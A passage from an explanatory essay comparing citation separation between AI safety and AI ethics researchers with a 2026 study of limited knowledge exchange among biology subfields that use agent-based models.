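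It could help if researchers from AI safety and AI ethics discussed whether interpretability belongs to safety, ethics or both before anyone calculates homophily. The Columbia students took a step in this direction by asking for comments on LessWrong, but that forum mainly represents AI safety. Lawyers and ethicists might have objected to different omissions.

Letting the people being measured help design a measure could bias it, because they have an interest in the results. If a funder rewards interdisciplinary work, a laboratory may favour categories that make its existing teams look diverse. Measures designed separately for each community would also be hard to compare. Agreeing on several classifications in advance and publishing the results for all of them could reduce both problems. If safety researchers and ethicists drew the boundary differently but both versions showed strong separation,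 neither group could easily attribute the separation to the other's definition.

### Is low exchange normal?

A comparison from biology suggests that specialties may commonly be much more separate than chance would predict. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, studied simulations in which individual agents, such as animals or cells, follow rules and interact. Ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers use much the same mathematics for these simulations, so a method developed in one subfield could be useful in another.

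The researchers collected 22,936 articles and used a language model to find 7,285 about biology and sort them by subfield. They checked 75 articles from each category by hand, without seeing the model's labels. The model was right for 93% of the articles it labelled ecology, 95% for epidemiology and 100% for oncology, but only 72% for other biology. They then shuffled the labels among articles from the same year 1,000 times to see how many citations would stay within each subfield by chance.

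| Subfield | Articles | Citations that stay inside | Expected by chance | Corrected separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3,654 | 83% | 58–65% | 0.56 |
| Epidemiology | 1,309 | 81% | 12–16% | 0.78 |
| Oncology | 347 | 69% | 2–5% | 0.68 |
| Other biology | 1,975 | 63% | 23–29% | 0.50 |

The last column is calculated from the midpoint of each chance range. It is zero at the chance level and one if every citation stays within the subfield. Ecologists have the highest raw percentage partly because there are so many ecology articles to cite. Once subfield size is taken into account, epidemiologists keep to their own subfield more than ecologists do.

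Authors also tend to publish in a single subfield. Of the 2,195 authors with at least two articles in the three named subfields since 2010, 91% published in only one. Among ecology authors, 12% also published in epidemiology or oncology, compared with 64% to 69% when Pugh and colleagues shuffled the articles' labels. Because this shuffling kept each article's author list intact, their null model suits this question better than the ones Roytburg and Miller used.

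By this standard, AI safety and AI ethics look less divided. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in their network as mixed, while 9% of the biologists crossed a boundary. The true difference is probably smaller, because Roytburg and Miller counted an author as mixed if even one abstract contained words from both keyword lists, whereas each biology article had a single label. AI safety and AI ethics researchers also study the same systems, unlike ecologists and cancer researchers, so one would expect them to have more contact. Applying the method used for the biologists to Roytburg and Miller's papers would give a fairer comparison.

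Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the separation in biology is unusually strong, because random labels are only a minimal baseline. A single example from biology also cannot show what is normal for AI. Comparing safety and ethics with other pairs of specialties at the same conferences, such as computer vision and robotics, would be more informative than another test against chance.

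The biologists also identified differences in vocabulary as a possible cause, which researchers could examine in AI. Ecologists usually write "individual-based model", while cancer researchers write "agent-based model", so a search for one term can miss much of the other literature. Epidemiologists favoured "individual-based model" until around 2010, but by 2024, 87% of their articles used only "agent-based model". If vocabulary affects who reads whom, their citations should have shifted away from ecology after the change. Pugh and colleagues did not examine citations over time, but such a test in AI could show whether ethicists cited more safety research after they began to write about "alignment" or "interpretability".
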